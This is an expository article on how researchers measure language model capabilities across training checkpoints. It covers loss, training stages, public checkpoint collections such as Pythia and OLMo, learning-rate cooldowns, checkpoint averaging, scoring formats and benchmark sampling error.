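# Measuring how language model capabilities develop across training checkpoints

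## Checkpoints, training stages and what counts as a capability

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its abilities from training, in which a developer runs a large amount of text through the model over weeks or months, adjusting it along the way. Developers save copies during training, partly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a working model that anyone with access can test. Tests on a series of checkpoints show when an ability appeared, how quickly it grew and whether later training weakened it. Published scores usually cover only the last checkpoint, so they don't show how the model's abilities developed.

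### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around a hundred thousand entries. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. What the function returns depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

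p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature T, and a low value puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the function again.

Training uses the same probabilities on text that already exists. At each position the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. The loss is the average penalty over N tokens:

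L = −(1/N) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, and a run that starts from random weights begins near that level. A program called the optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such adjustment of all the weights is a training step. Each step uses a batch of text, so at two million tokens per batch a model has processed a trillion tokens after 500,000 steps. Researchers record when something happens in a run by steps, tokens or compute (the amount of arithmetic used so far). Steps convert to tokens at a fixed rate only while the batch size stays the same.

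The loss measures how well a model predicts text overall, but it is a poor guide to any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a million is the name of a capital city that a well-informed reader could have supplied. If the model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.9, it has learned the capitals, but the average loss has fallen by only 0.0000045, which is too little to see on a chart. More generally, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, the loss shows how much a model improves with more compute, but not which skills it gains or when.

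### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint needs only the weights for testing, but a developer who plans to continue training from it also wants the optimizer state, which includes running averages from earlier steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Its mid-training run started from step 1,907,359 of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and loaded both the weights and the optimizer state. The run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and the later reinforcement learning saved one every 200 steps.

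Harding and Sharadin define a model as its architecture and weights, and treat the tokenizer, the prompt and the method of picking tokens as background conditions of a test. They present this as a convention, chosen for its usefulness. It suits checkpoints well because each checkpoint counts as a separate model, and a researcher can hold the conditions fixed while the weights change, or vary the conditions to see how much a score depends on them.

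### The stages of training

Pretraining is next-token training on a very large and varied collection of text, and it takes up most of the run. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, selected collection that has a larger share of material such as mathematics and code. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the model into something people can use. A base model is one that has had no post-training.

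*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger of the two models, which has 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

The term "mid-training" is recent and has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) covers any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, count training on longer texts as part of mid-training, while the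 Olmo team lists it separately. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, call the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning "continued pre-training". Two developers' checkpoints marked "end of pretraining" may therefore have been trained on quite different data. The label "base model" can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into their mid-training data, so their base model had already trained on many questions and answers before post-training began.

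Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction. Many developers then train the model to favour the better of two responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, the grader can be a simple program that checks a sum or runs code. By this point training no longer minimizes the pretraining loss, so no single loss curve covers the whole of training.

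A model's training history can also branch and merge. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights, producing a checkpoint that was not part of either run. They then trained three separate models from the finished base model: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one trained with reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning first. They released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, and much of the public research on how capabilities develop depends on such releases.

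### What a score mixes together

Given the words "The capital of France is", a base model partway through pretraining might put a probability of 0.6 on "Paris" and far less on any other city. If the same question is multiple-choice, with London, Rome, Paris and Madrid labelled A to D, the model might put 0.27 on A, 0.25 on B, 0.24 on C and 0.24 on D, and so wrongly answer A.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the difficulty occurs in practice. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that a model answering a multiple-choice question has to find the right phrase and then map it to the right letter, a skill known as symbol binding. An evaluation can instead leave out the letters and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) calls this the cloze formulation and recommends it for models that have some knowledge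 of a subject but have not yet acquired the multiple-choice skill.

The score also depends on how the answer is marked. If a model answers a four-option question by writing "Paris, on the Seine" instead of the letter C, a marking program that accepts only the letter records a zero, while one that looks for the word "Paris" records a one. A model that picks letters at random gets about a quarter of such questions right. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the answer among the reasons for an isolated failure, and treats such a failure as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

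A score depends on what the model can do, what it does under a given prompt, and what the test records, and any of these can change between checkpoints. If the score on a multiple-choice test of capital cities jumps, the model may have learned some geography. It may also have learned that the letters stand for answer options, or only begun to write its answers in a form the grading program can parse.

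Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance, following Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes, and seldom ask whether a failure came from something irrelevant to competence, such as an unfamiliar format or a limit on computation. A model faces such a limit when it has to answer at once but would have succeeded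 with room to write out its steps.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes defining a model's competence as the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance as the behaviour that a prompt brings out. This definition fits the capitals example exactly. It fits less well when the task is to repair a large program, because countless different texts would count as success and the practical test is to have the model attempt the repair.

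Harding and Sharadin give a broader account, on which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses, but they also want to rule out successes that come about for the wrong reason. If a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. They therefore object to the looser view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some prompt, because the prompt may supply the answer.

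### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It includes rewording the prompt, adding a few solved examples, allowing room for intermediate steps, supplying tools such as a calculator, and sometimes fine-tuning the model. Weak elicitation makes a checkpoint look less capable than it is. This problem can grow later in training, because post-training teaches models to decline certain requests, and a refusal gets the same score as an inability to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 takes several of its scores on tests for help with biological and chemical weapons from an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results.

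Fine-tuning makes it hard to decide whether a checkpoint has a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (direct intervention on the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. This distinction is clear but strict. If a base model needs fifty fine-tuning examples to learn what the letters A to D are for in a multiple-choice geography test, it counts as lacking the capability, even though the examples taught it no geography. But if any amount of further training is allowed, an early checkpoint has every capability of the final model, since further training is how the final model was produced. Any claim that a checkpoint "has" a capability therefore depends on how much elicitation is allowed, and it is better to state that allowance.

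### Two senses of emergence

A 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues made the word "emergence" common in this field. It defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and larger ones have, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). The comparison is between separate models, each normally taken at the end of its training. Researchers disagree about whether abilities really arrive suddenly as models get larger or only seem to because of how they are scored. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some writers use the word more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained.

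In the study of checkpoints, "emergence" means the appearance of an ability while one model trains. Liu and colleagues define the emergence time of a task as the first training step at which performance exceeds a set threshold. One of their tasks, in which the model must return the capital of a given country, is close to the capitals example. Work on model size is relevant to this second sense of emergence because Wei and colleagues count compute and training data, as well as the number of weights, as part of scale. Compute and data also grow during a single run, but the number of weights stays fixed. A half-trained large model and a finished small one may have used the same compute and still differ in what they can do, so evidence about one kind of emergence does not automatically apply to the other.

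### Why anyone measures development

The most obvious reason to test checkpoints during training is money. Ettinger and colleagues put the Olmo 3 32B run, from the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning model, at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. A fault that goes unnoticed for two weeks is therefore expensive. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions problems such as sudden spikes in the loss and a subtle bug in the code that split the model across processors. Tests on checkpoints give a warning separate from the loss, though the results of a broad test can be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that when a score on school mathematics problems stalls, the trouble might lie in arithmetic, planning or understanding the question.

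Developers also use checkpoint scores to choose training data. They train small models on different data mixtures, compare the scores, and use the best mixture for the large run. This works only if a small or early model's score helps predict the score of a large, finished one, which is far from guaranteed.

Other researchers want to understand how models learn. The final weights show what a model learned, but they reveal little about how it learned it or which skills had to come before others. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) covers work that tracks a model's internal mechanisms as they form, and it recommends shifting the debate about emergence from model size to the training process.

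Developers also want to know about some abilities early, such as skill in breaking into computer systems. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and judges risk by the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In early 2026, signs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview suggested that the model would be very strong, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide use of an early version inside the company. Anthropic was worried about damage to its own infrastructure, a risk that begins well before any public release.

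## Choosing the training run and the checkpoints

Developers can save checkpoints of their own models whenever they like, but everyone else has to use released intermediate checkpoints, which are scarce. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) calls this shortage a major challenge for research on pretraining. The choice of run determines how early in training a researcher can look and how precisely they can date a change. It also determines the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) at every checkpoint, which affects scores more than one might expect.

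### The public collections

The most controlled collection is EleutherAI's *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a large English dataset called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version of the data processed the same text in the same order. The released software can rebuild the batch for any step, so a researcher can check exactly what text a model had been trained on before it acquired an ability.

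EleutherAI later added two smaller sizes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) then trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and which data goes into each batch. Two of the 410M runs had sudden spikes in the loss and finished as outliers, so it is worth checking a run's loss log before using its checkpoints. Repeated runs of larger models are harder to get. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7B runs whose checkpoints nobody had published.

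Pythia's weakness is that it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), and its successor Olmo 3 on more. Two recent models, SmolLM3 (3B, from Hugging Face) and Apertus (8B), were trained on even more tokens, but their released checkpoints are much further apart. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used SmolLM3 in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used Apertus.

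The LLM360 project releases training data and logs along with its checkpoints. Liu and colleagues paired two of its 7B models, Amber and Crystal, because Amber's data was mostly ordinary language and Crystal's leaned towards code. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how the project matched each checkpoint of the 65B model K2 to the exact chunk of data that produced it and logged major incidents such as loss spikes. The newer *K2-V2* (2025) also comes with its full training history.

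The table compares the collections whose checkpoint spacing matters most in the discussion below. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed most of them to choose models for a study of early training.

| Collection | Sizes | Training tokens | Public checkpoints | Stages | Runs per size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M–12B | 300B | 154: the start, powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | Pretraining | 1 | Biderman and colleagues |
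| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 300B | The same 154 | Pretraining | 10, counting the original | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1B–32B | About 4T (1B and 7B) | For the 7B, several before step 1,000 and many after | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training | 1 | He and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9T, then 150–200B | For the 7B, the start, then about every 4B tokens | Pretraining, mid-training, long texts, post-training | 1 | Ettinger and colleagues |
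| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T | Every 40,000 steps, or 94B tokens | Three training stages | 1 | Holmström and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B | 15T | About every 210B tokens | Pretraining, mid-training | 1 | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |

### Spacing and resolution

Pythia has 154 checkpoints, spaced more closely at the beginning of training because models change fastest then. They are the untrained model at step 0, ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 more, one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

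Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so step 512 comes after about 1.07 billion tokens and step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion. If a model fails a test at step 512 and passes it at step 1,000, the change happened somewhere in that billion tokens, and further testing can't narrow it down. The total number of training tokens almost doubles between these two checkpoints, but grows by less than 1% between neighbouring checkpoints near the end of the run.

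This matters because several changes happen around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues saw models start to give non-random answers at roughly that point, and other researchers place the formation of induction heads there too. A study by He and colleagues examined the readout, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, and found that in Pythia it reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600. They used the checkpoints at 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so even the best public set of checkpoints gives only a rough outline of the reorganisation.

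Other collections have no checkpoints from this period. Olmo 3 has no public checkpoint between the start and step 1,000, when it had processed about 4.2 billion tokens, while Pythia has eleven in the same stretch. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms ("I am" over "I are") before 100 million tokens, or around step 48, but they could not look for the same turning point in Olmo 3.

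Widely spaced checkpoints can limit how precisely a study dates a change. Holmström and colleagues measured how far a model's internal states for different languages overlap. In a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, the overlap jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In SmolLM3, it was already high at the first checkpoint they tested, so they could conclude only that it arose sometime in the first 94 billion tokens of training.

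Researchers also reduce testing by evaluating only some of the available checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens. They describe this as roughly one checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, but over a full trillion it is one every 50 billion. That spacing may be enough to order skills that appear far apart, but it cannot separate two that appear 10 billion tokens apart.

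### Finding a change with fewer tests

Researchers who only want to know when a model first passes a test don't need to run every checkpoint. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used binary search on Pythia. They first confirmed that the final checkpoint gave the right answer, then tested one in the middle. They continued with the earlier half of the range after a pass and the later half after a failure. Because each test halves the range, searching 154 checkpoints takes about eight tests. They dated the change to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it.

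If a model starts to pass at step 3,000, the search tests steps 66,000, 28,000, 9,000, 256, 4,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and returns a date of 2,500. At about eight tests per run, the 50 runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied need about 400 tests instead of 7,700.

The method assumes that once a model passes, it keeps passing at every later checkpoint. If this model passed from step 3,000 to 20,000, failed until 90,000 and then passed again, it would fail the first test, at step 66,000. The search would then discard all earlier checkpoints and date the ability to about step 90,000. If the model instead lapsed only between steps 40,000 and 60,000, the search would return step 2,500 and miss the lapse, because none of the eight tests falls in that range.

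Baherwani and colleagues found that the assumption held for their tasks, each of which was a single prompt with one correct next token. It is less safe for broader tests. In the same model family, van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they studied except 410M. A sensible compromise is to test about a dozen checkpoints across the whole run first, then use binary search only within an interval where the score crosses the threshold once.

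### Steps, tokens, compute or loss

Steps are the natural unit within one run because the checkpoint files are named by step, but they compare badly across runs because the number of tokens per step varies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses both Pythia, at about 2 million tokens per step, and a related family called Parc-Pythia, at 0.5 million, so step 4,000 is about 8 billion tokens into training for Pythia and 2 billion for Parc-Pythia. Tokens per step can also differ within a family. OLMo 2 1B took about 1.9 million steps to train on 4 trillion tokens and OLMo 2 7B took about 930,000, so at step 500,000 the larger model had trained on roughly twice as many tokens.

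Measuring training in tokens fixes this and is usually the best default, but token counts aren't perfectly comparable. Tokenizers differ, so a token may cover more text in one model than in another. OLMo 2's vocabulary, for example, is about twice the size of Pythia's. Token counts can also include repeated data. The version of the Pile without near-duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

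Compute is the better axis for comparing how much computation models need to learn an ability. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is 6 × weights × tokens. By this estimate, Pythia 12B had used as much compute by about step 4,900 as Pythia 410M used in its entire run. A larger model may therefore learn an ability from fewer tokens than a smaller one but use more compute, so which model comes first can depend on the axis.

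Using loss as the horizontal axis compares models by how well they predict text, which helps show whether two models with equal loss have the same skills. Both losses have to come from the same text and, if they are averages per token, the same tokenizer. Loss is also a poor measure of training progress when the learning rate changes, because lowering the rate lowers the loss quickly.

Percentage of the run completed is a poor measure for comparing checkpoint collections, because one per cent is 3 billion tokens in Pythia's training and 59 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining.

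### Why unfinished runs score low

Developers raise the learning rate to a peak during a short warm-up and later lower it. While the rate is high, each batch changes the weights a lot, so they keep overshooting their best values. Lowering the rate lets them settle. A checkpoint saved before this cooldown therefore scores lower than the same training would have scored after it.

In the popular cosine schedule the rate starts to fall as soon as warm-up ends. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, give the formula:

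lr(t) = ½ · lr_peak · (1 + cos(π (t − T_warmup) / (T_max − T_warmup)))

Here t is the current step and T_max is the last step. The learning rate is still about 85% of its peak a quarter of the way from the end of warm-up to the end of the run, and about 15% three quarters of the way. Because T_max is part of the formula, the developer has to fix the length of the run in advance, and two runs of different lengths have different learning rates at the same token count.

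To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules and compared them with checkpoints from the same two points in a 160-billion-token run. They gave all four the same brief fine-tuning, then tested them on easy competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled answers was right.

| Tokens read | Type of run | General benchmarks | Easiest mathematics problems | Next level up |
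|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | Complete | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20B | Cut from the longer run | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40B | Complete | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40B | Cut from the longer run | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The difference is tiny on general benchmarks but large in mathematics. Someone with only the long run would see the score on the easiest problems fall from 11.4 to 9.4 and might conclude that the model was forgetting, but the complete runs show no such fall. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to both the missing cooldown and the repeated data in the shorter runs, so the learning rate can't explain all of it. Some of the gap may also be chance, since there was only one run per condition.

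The same problem affects comparisons between collections. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished its schedule, while OLMo 2 is less than a tenth of the way through its own. If Pythia did better on some test at that point, the result would be weak evidence of which data or design was better.

### Cooldown branches and constant rates

The most direct remedy is to finish the learning rate schedule on a copy of the checkpoint. A researcher trains the copy for a while as the learning rate falls towards zero, then tests it, leaving the main run unchanged. This requires the optimizer state, or a way to restart without it that does little damage, and enough compute to train the model.

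Cooldown branches work best with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. A branch can start from any point in the constant phase, and the developer doesn't have to decide the length of the run beforehand. Checkpoints from this phase also have the same learning rate, so they are fairer to compare with each other than checkpoints from a cosine run, though they all score lower than they would after a cooldown.

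The data in the branch should stay the same if the aim is to measure the cooldown alone. Developers often switch to better data when the cooldown starts, which makes the two effects hard to separate. On a test of practical instructions in *How2Everything* (2026), OLMo 2 1B's score rose only from 1.51 to 1.59 over the last 770,000 steps of pretraining, then rose to 6.39 after mid-training. Those scores alone don't show how much of the later increase came from the new data and how much from the change of schedule.

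Cooldown branches take a lot of compute for large models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a run of 25 trillion tokens with a constant learning rate up to 20 trillion. It estimates that four cooldown branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would have required another 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining budget.

### Averaging the weights

A cheaper remedy needs no training. It takes several recent checkpoints from the plateau and averages their weights, number by number, into one model. Tian and colleagues show why this resembles a cooldown. Let θ_0 to θ_k be successive checkpoints, and let g_i be the total change that training subtracted between checkpoint i−1 and checkpoint i. Then:

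θ_j = θ_0 − (g_1 + … + g_j)

An average gives checkpoint j a share c_j, with all the shares adding up to 1. Substituting the first line into the average gives:

θ_avg = θ_0 − (w_1 g_1 + … + w_k g_k), where w_i = c_i + … + c_k

The average therefore includes every change between checkpoints, but scales each one down, with later changes scaled down more. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the three changes are multiplied by ¾, ½ and ¼, which imitates a linear learning rate decay. Unequal weights can imitate other decay schedules. For any decreasing sequence of scaling factors w_1, …, w_k, the checkpoint weights are c_i = w_i − w_{i+1}, with c_k = w_k and c_0 = 1 − w_1.

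Averaging checkpoints only approximates a real cooldown. In a real cooldown, smaller steps lead to different weights, and so to different updates, while the average reuses the updates from the run at a high learning rate.

In practice, averaging checkpoints from a constant-learning-rate run works well as a substitute for a cooldown. ByteDance's Seed team, in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), branched a run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, one at a constant rate and one with a cooldown. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints beat the cooldown branch early on and roughly matched it later. Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison over 400 billion tokens, using the same high-quality data in both branches. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 for the cooldown branch.

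The NVIDIA results are more mixed. During the constant-rate phase, averaging raised the mean score on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, though this gain is slightly inflated because it uses the best of three window lengths at each checkpoint. In tests on a smaller model, averages beat real cooldowns of about 500 billion tokens but not those of 1 trillion or more. Averaging seems to be a good substitute for a short cooldown but a weaker substitute for a long one. It can still help after the learning rate has fallen. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), an equal average of 13 checkpoints from the final phase ranked best among the merges tested.

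Checkpoints must be close together to merge well. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) tested pairs of Baichuan2 checkpoints on an exam benchmark. Merging the checkpoints at 1.98 and 2.2 trillion tokens gave 56.7%, against 55.0% for the later one alone. Merging those at 0.22 and 2.2 trillion gave 25.3%, barely better than the earlier one's 23.9%. The spacing that works depends on the stage of training. The ByteDance team found that averaging ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart suited a model with 13 billion weights. They also found that 204 billion tokens into training, when the weights were still changing quickly, spacings of 16 billion or more made the model worse than no averaging.

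Single checkpoints are better than checkpoint averages for finding out when a capability changed. An average of ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart covers 72 billion tokens, and the newest checkpoint gets only a tenth of the weight, so a new ability may not show until the average includes several more checkpoints. Averages and cooldown branches are better for measuring how capable the model was by a given point in training.

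### Faulty and mislabelled files

Some released checkpoints are wrong. Holmström and colleagues collected 40 intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual family from 2022, and found that 10 were byte-identical duplicates, in five pairs:

| Model | Steps with identical files |
|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| BLOOM-3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
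| BLOOM-7b1 | 100,000 and 200,000 |

They couldn't tell which label in each pair was right, so they dropped both files from every pair, a quarter of the collection. The 560M pair would have distorted a learning curve the most. Depending on which label was wrong, the curve would have shown a model that had either nearly reached its final ability at step 10,000 or lost most of its ability by step 500,000.

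Comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) catches exact duplicates in minutes, but it won't catch a unique file with the wrong step number. Measuring every checkpoint's loss on the same text usually catches this error, at least early in training, because the mislabeled checkpoint's loss doesn't fit the curve formed by the others.

Using a good checkpoint incorrectly can also distort a result. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* ran all its Pythia models with 32-bit numbers because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in their training. Amber's files are numbered 0 to 359 instead of by training step, so users have to convert the numbers to steps before plotting. The finished OLMo 2 base model has already been through mid-training, so adding it to the end of a pretraining curve produces a jump that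 pretraining did not cause.

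## Choosing a score and estimating its noise

Testing the same checkpoints on the same questions can produce different learning curves, depending on whether the score counts correct answers or measures probabilities. Both curves will also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Before interpreting a rise or a dip, a researcher needs to know what changes in the model affect the score and how much the score varies by chance.

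### Four ways to score an answer

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. On a multiple-choice test, the marking program usually takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the probability of the correct answer, "Paris", rises from 0.05 to 0.30 while "London" stays at 0.35, the model has learned a good deal but its accuracy has not changed.

Exact match is the usual score for written answers. It gives a point only if the model's text matches a reference answer, often after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. It marks correct answers wrong if they are worded differently, and it gives no credit for getting seven steps of an eight-step problem right. Coding tests avoid the wording problem by running the model's code, but code that fails one test case still scores zero.

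The probability of the correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, responds to much smaller improvements. But it can rise without the answer becoming the model's first choice, and it shrinks as answers get longer. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.11.

Bits per byte corrects for length:

BPB = −(1/B) Σ_t log₂ p(x_t | question, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

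Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of the correct answer, and B is its length in bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.74 bits over 5 bytes, or 0.15 bits per byte. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.03, which is better because lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers.

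Bits per byte scores one fixed wording, so a model can get better at writing working programs without giving more probability to the reference program. The model also never has to generate a solution itself. The calculation supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, so a model that would have made a mistake on line two is still given the correct line two when it is scored on line three.

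Scores based on probability usually give steadier curves. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models for 210 billion tokens each and measured how consistently each score rose, on a scale where 1 means it never fell. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, consistency was 0.79 for the ordinary score and 0.98 for the probability-based one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probability-based score was less consistent, at 0.30 compared with 0.74 for exact match.

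### What the format does to an early checkpoint

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In the standard format, the model picks a letter, and guessing gives 25%. The models that Madaan and colleagues trained averaged 25.9% in this format after 210 billion tokens. In the fill-in (cloze) format, which has no letters, the same models averaged 37.5%, and their score had risen steadily throughout training. Someone who used only the standard format would have concluded that the models had learned none of the material.

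The advantage reverses later in training. In a 13B model, the standard score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and then stayed above the cloze score (a later section discusses whether such jumps are real). The finished Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format. Changing formats partway through a learning curve will therefore add a jump that doesn't reflect a change in the model, so it is safer to run both formats from start to finish. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for early comparisons, partly because the two scores correlate at 0.92 across 70 models. But that correlation compares formats within the same models, so it doesn't directly show that an early cloze score predicts a later standard score.

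Free-response questions are the hardest format for an early checkpoint. Guessing almost never works, so even a low score is evidence of some ability. But scores stay near zero for a long time, and they don't distinguish a checkpoint that has learned half of what it needs from one that has learned nothing. The same 7B models got 4.1% on GSM8K and 1.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Smaller changes in set-up matter too. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open 7B model from the Zhongguancun Academy. Near the end of general pretraining, the base model scored about 59.5% on a sample of MMLU. In a separate series of tests that briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint first, the score at the end of the same stage was 44.2%. Each series can be informative by itself, but scores from the two don't belong on the same curve.

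### The sample of questions

A test is a sample from all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample of equal quality would have given a different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has N questions, the standard error (the typical size of this difference) is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

At 50% accuracy, a 50-question test has a standard error of 7.1 points, and a 1,425-question test has a standard error of 1.3 points. About 95% of sample scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 50% on the shorter test is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 64%.

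Those are the test sizes in *ZGCM-1*, which evaluated 54 base checkpoints between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens. It used 1,425 questions for MMLU but only 50 each for GSM-Symbolic and Minerva Math (two mathematics tests) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). It also reported averages over groups of five checkpoints. The last column below applies the formula to both groups and combines the results as if the groups had answered separate sets of questions.

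| Test | Questions | Around 2.5T tokens | End | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,425 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 50 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Minerva Math | 50 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 14.8 | 9.8 |

No gain in the table reaches two standard errors, not even the gain on the large test. Over the whole run, however, MMLU rose by 33 points and GSM-Symbolic by 63, far more than sampling error could produce. The developers suggest that knowledge levels off while mathematics keeps improving. They may be right, but the late gains in the table are weak evidence for this.

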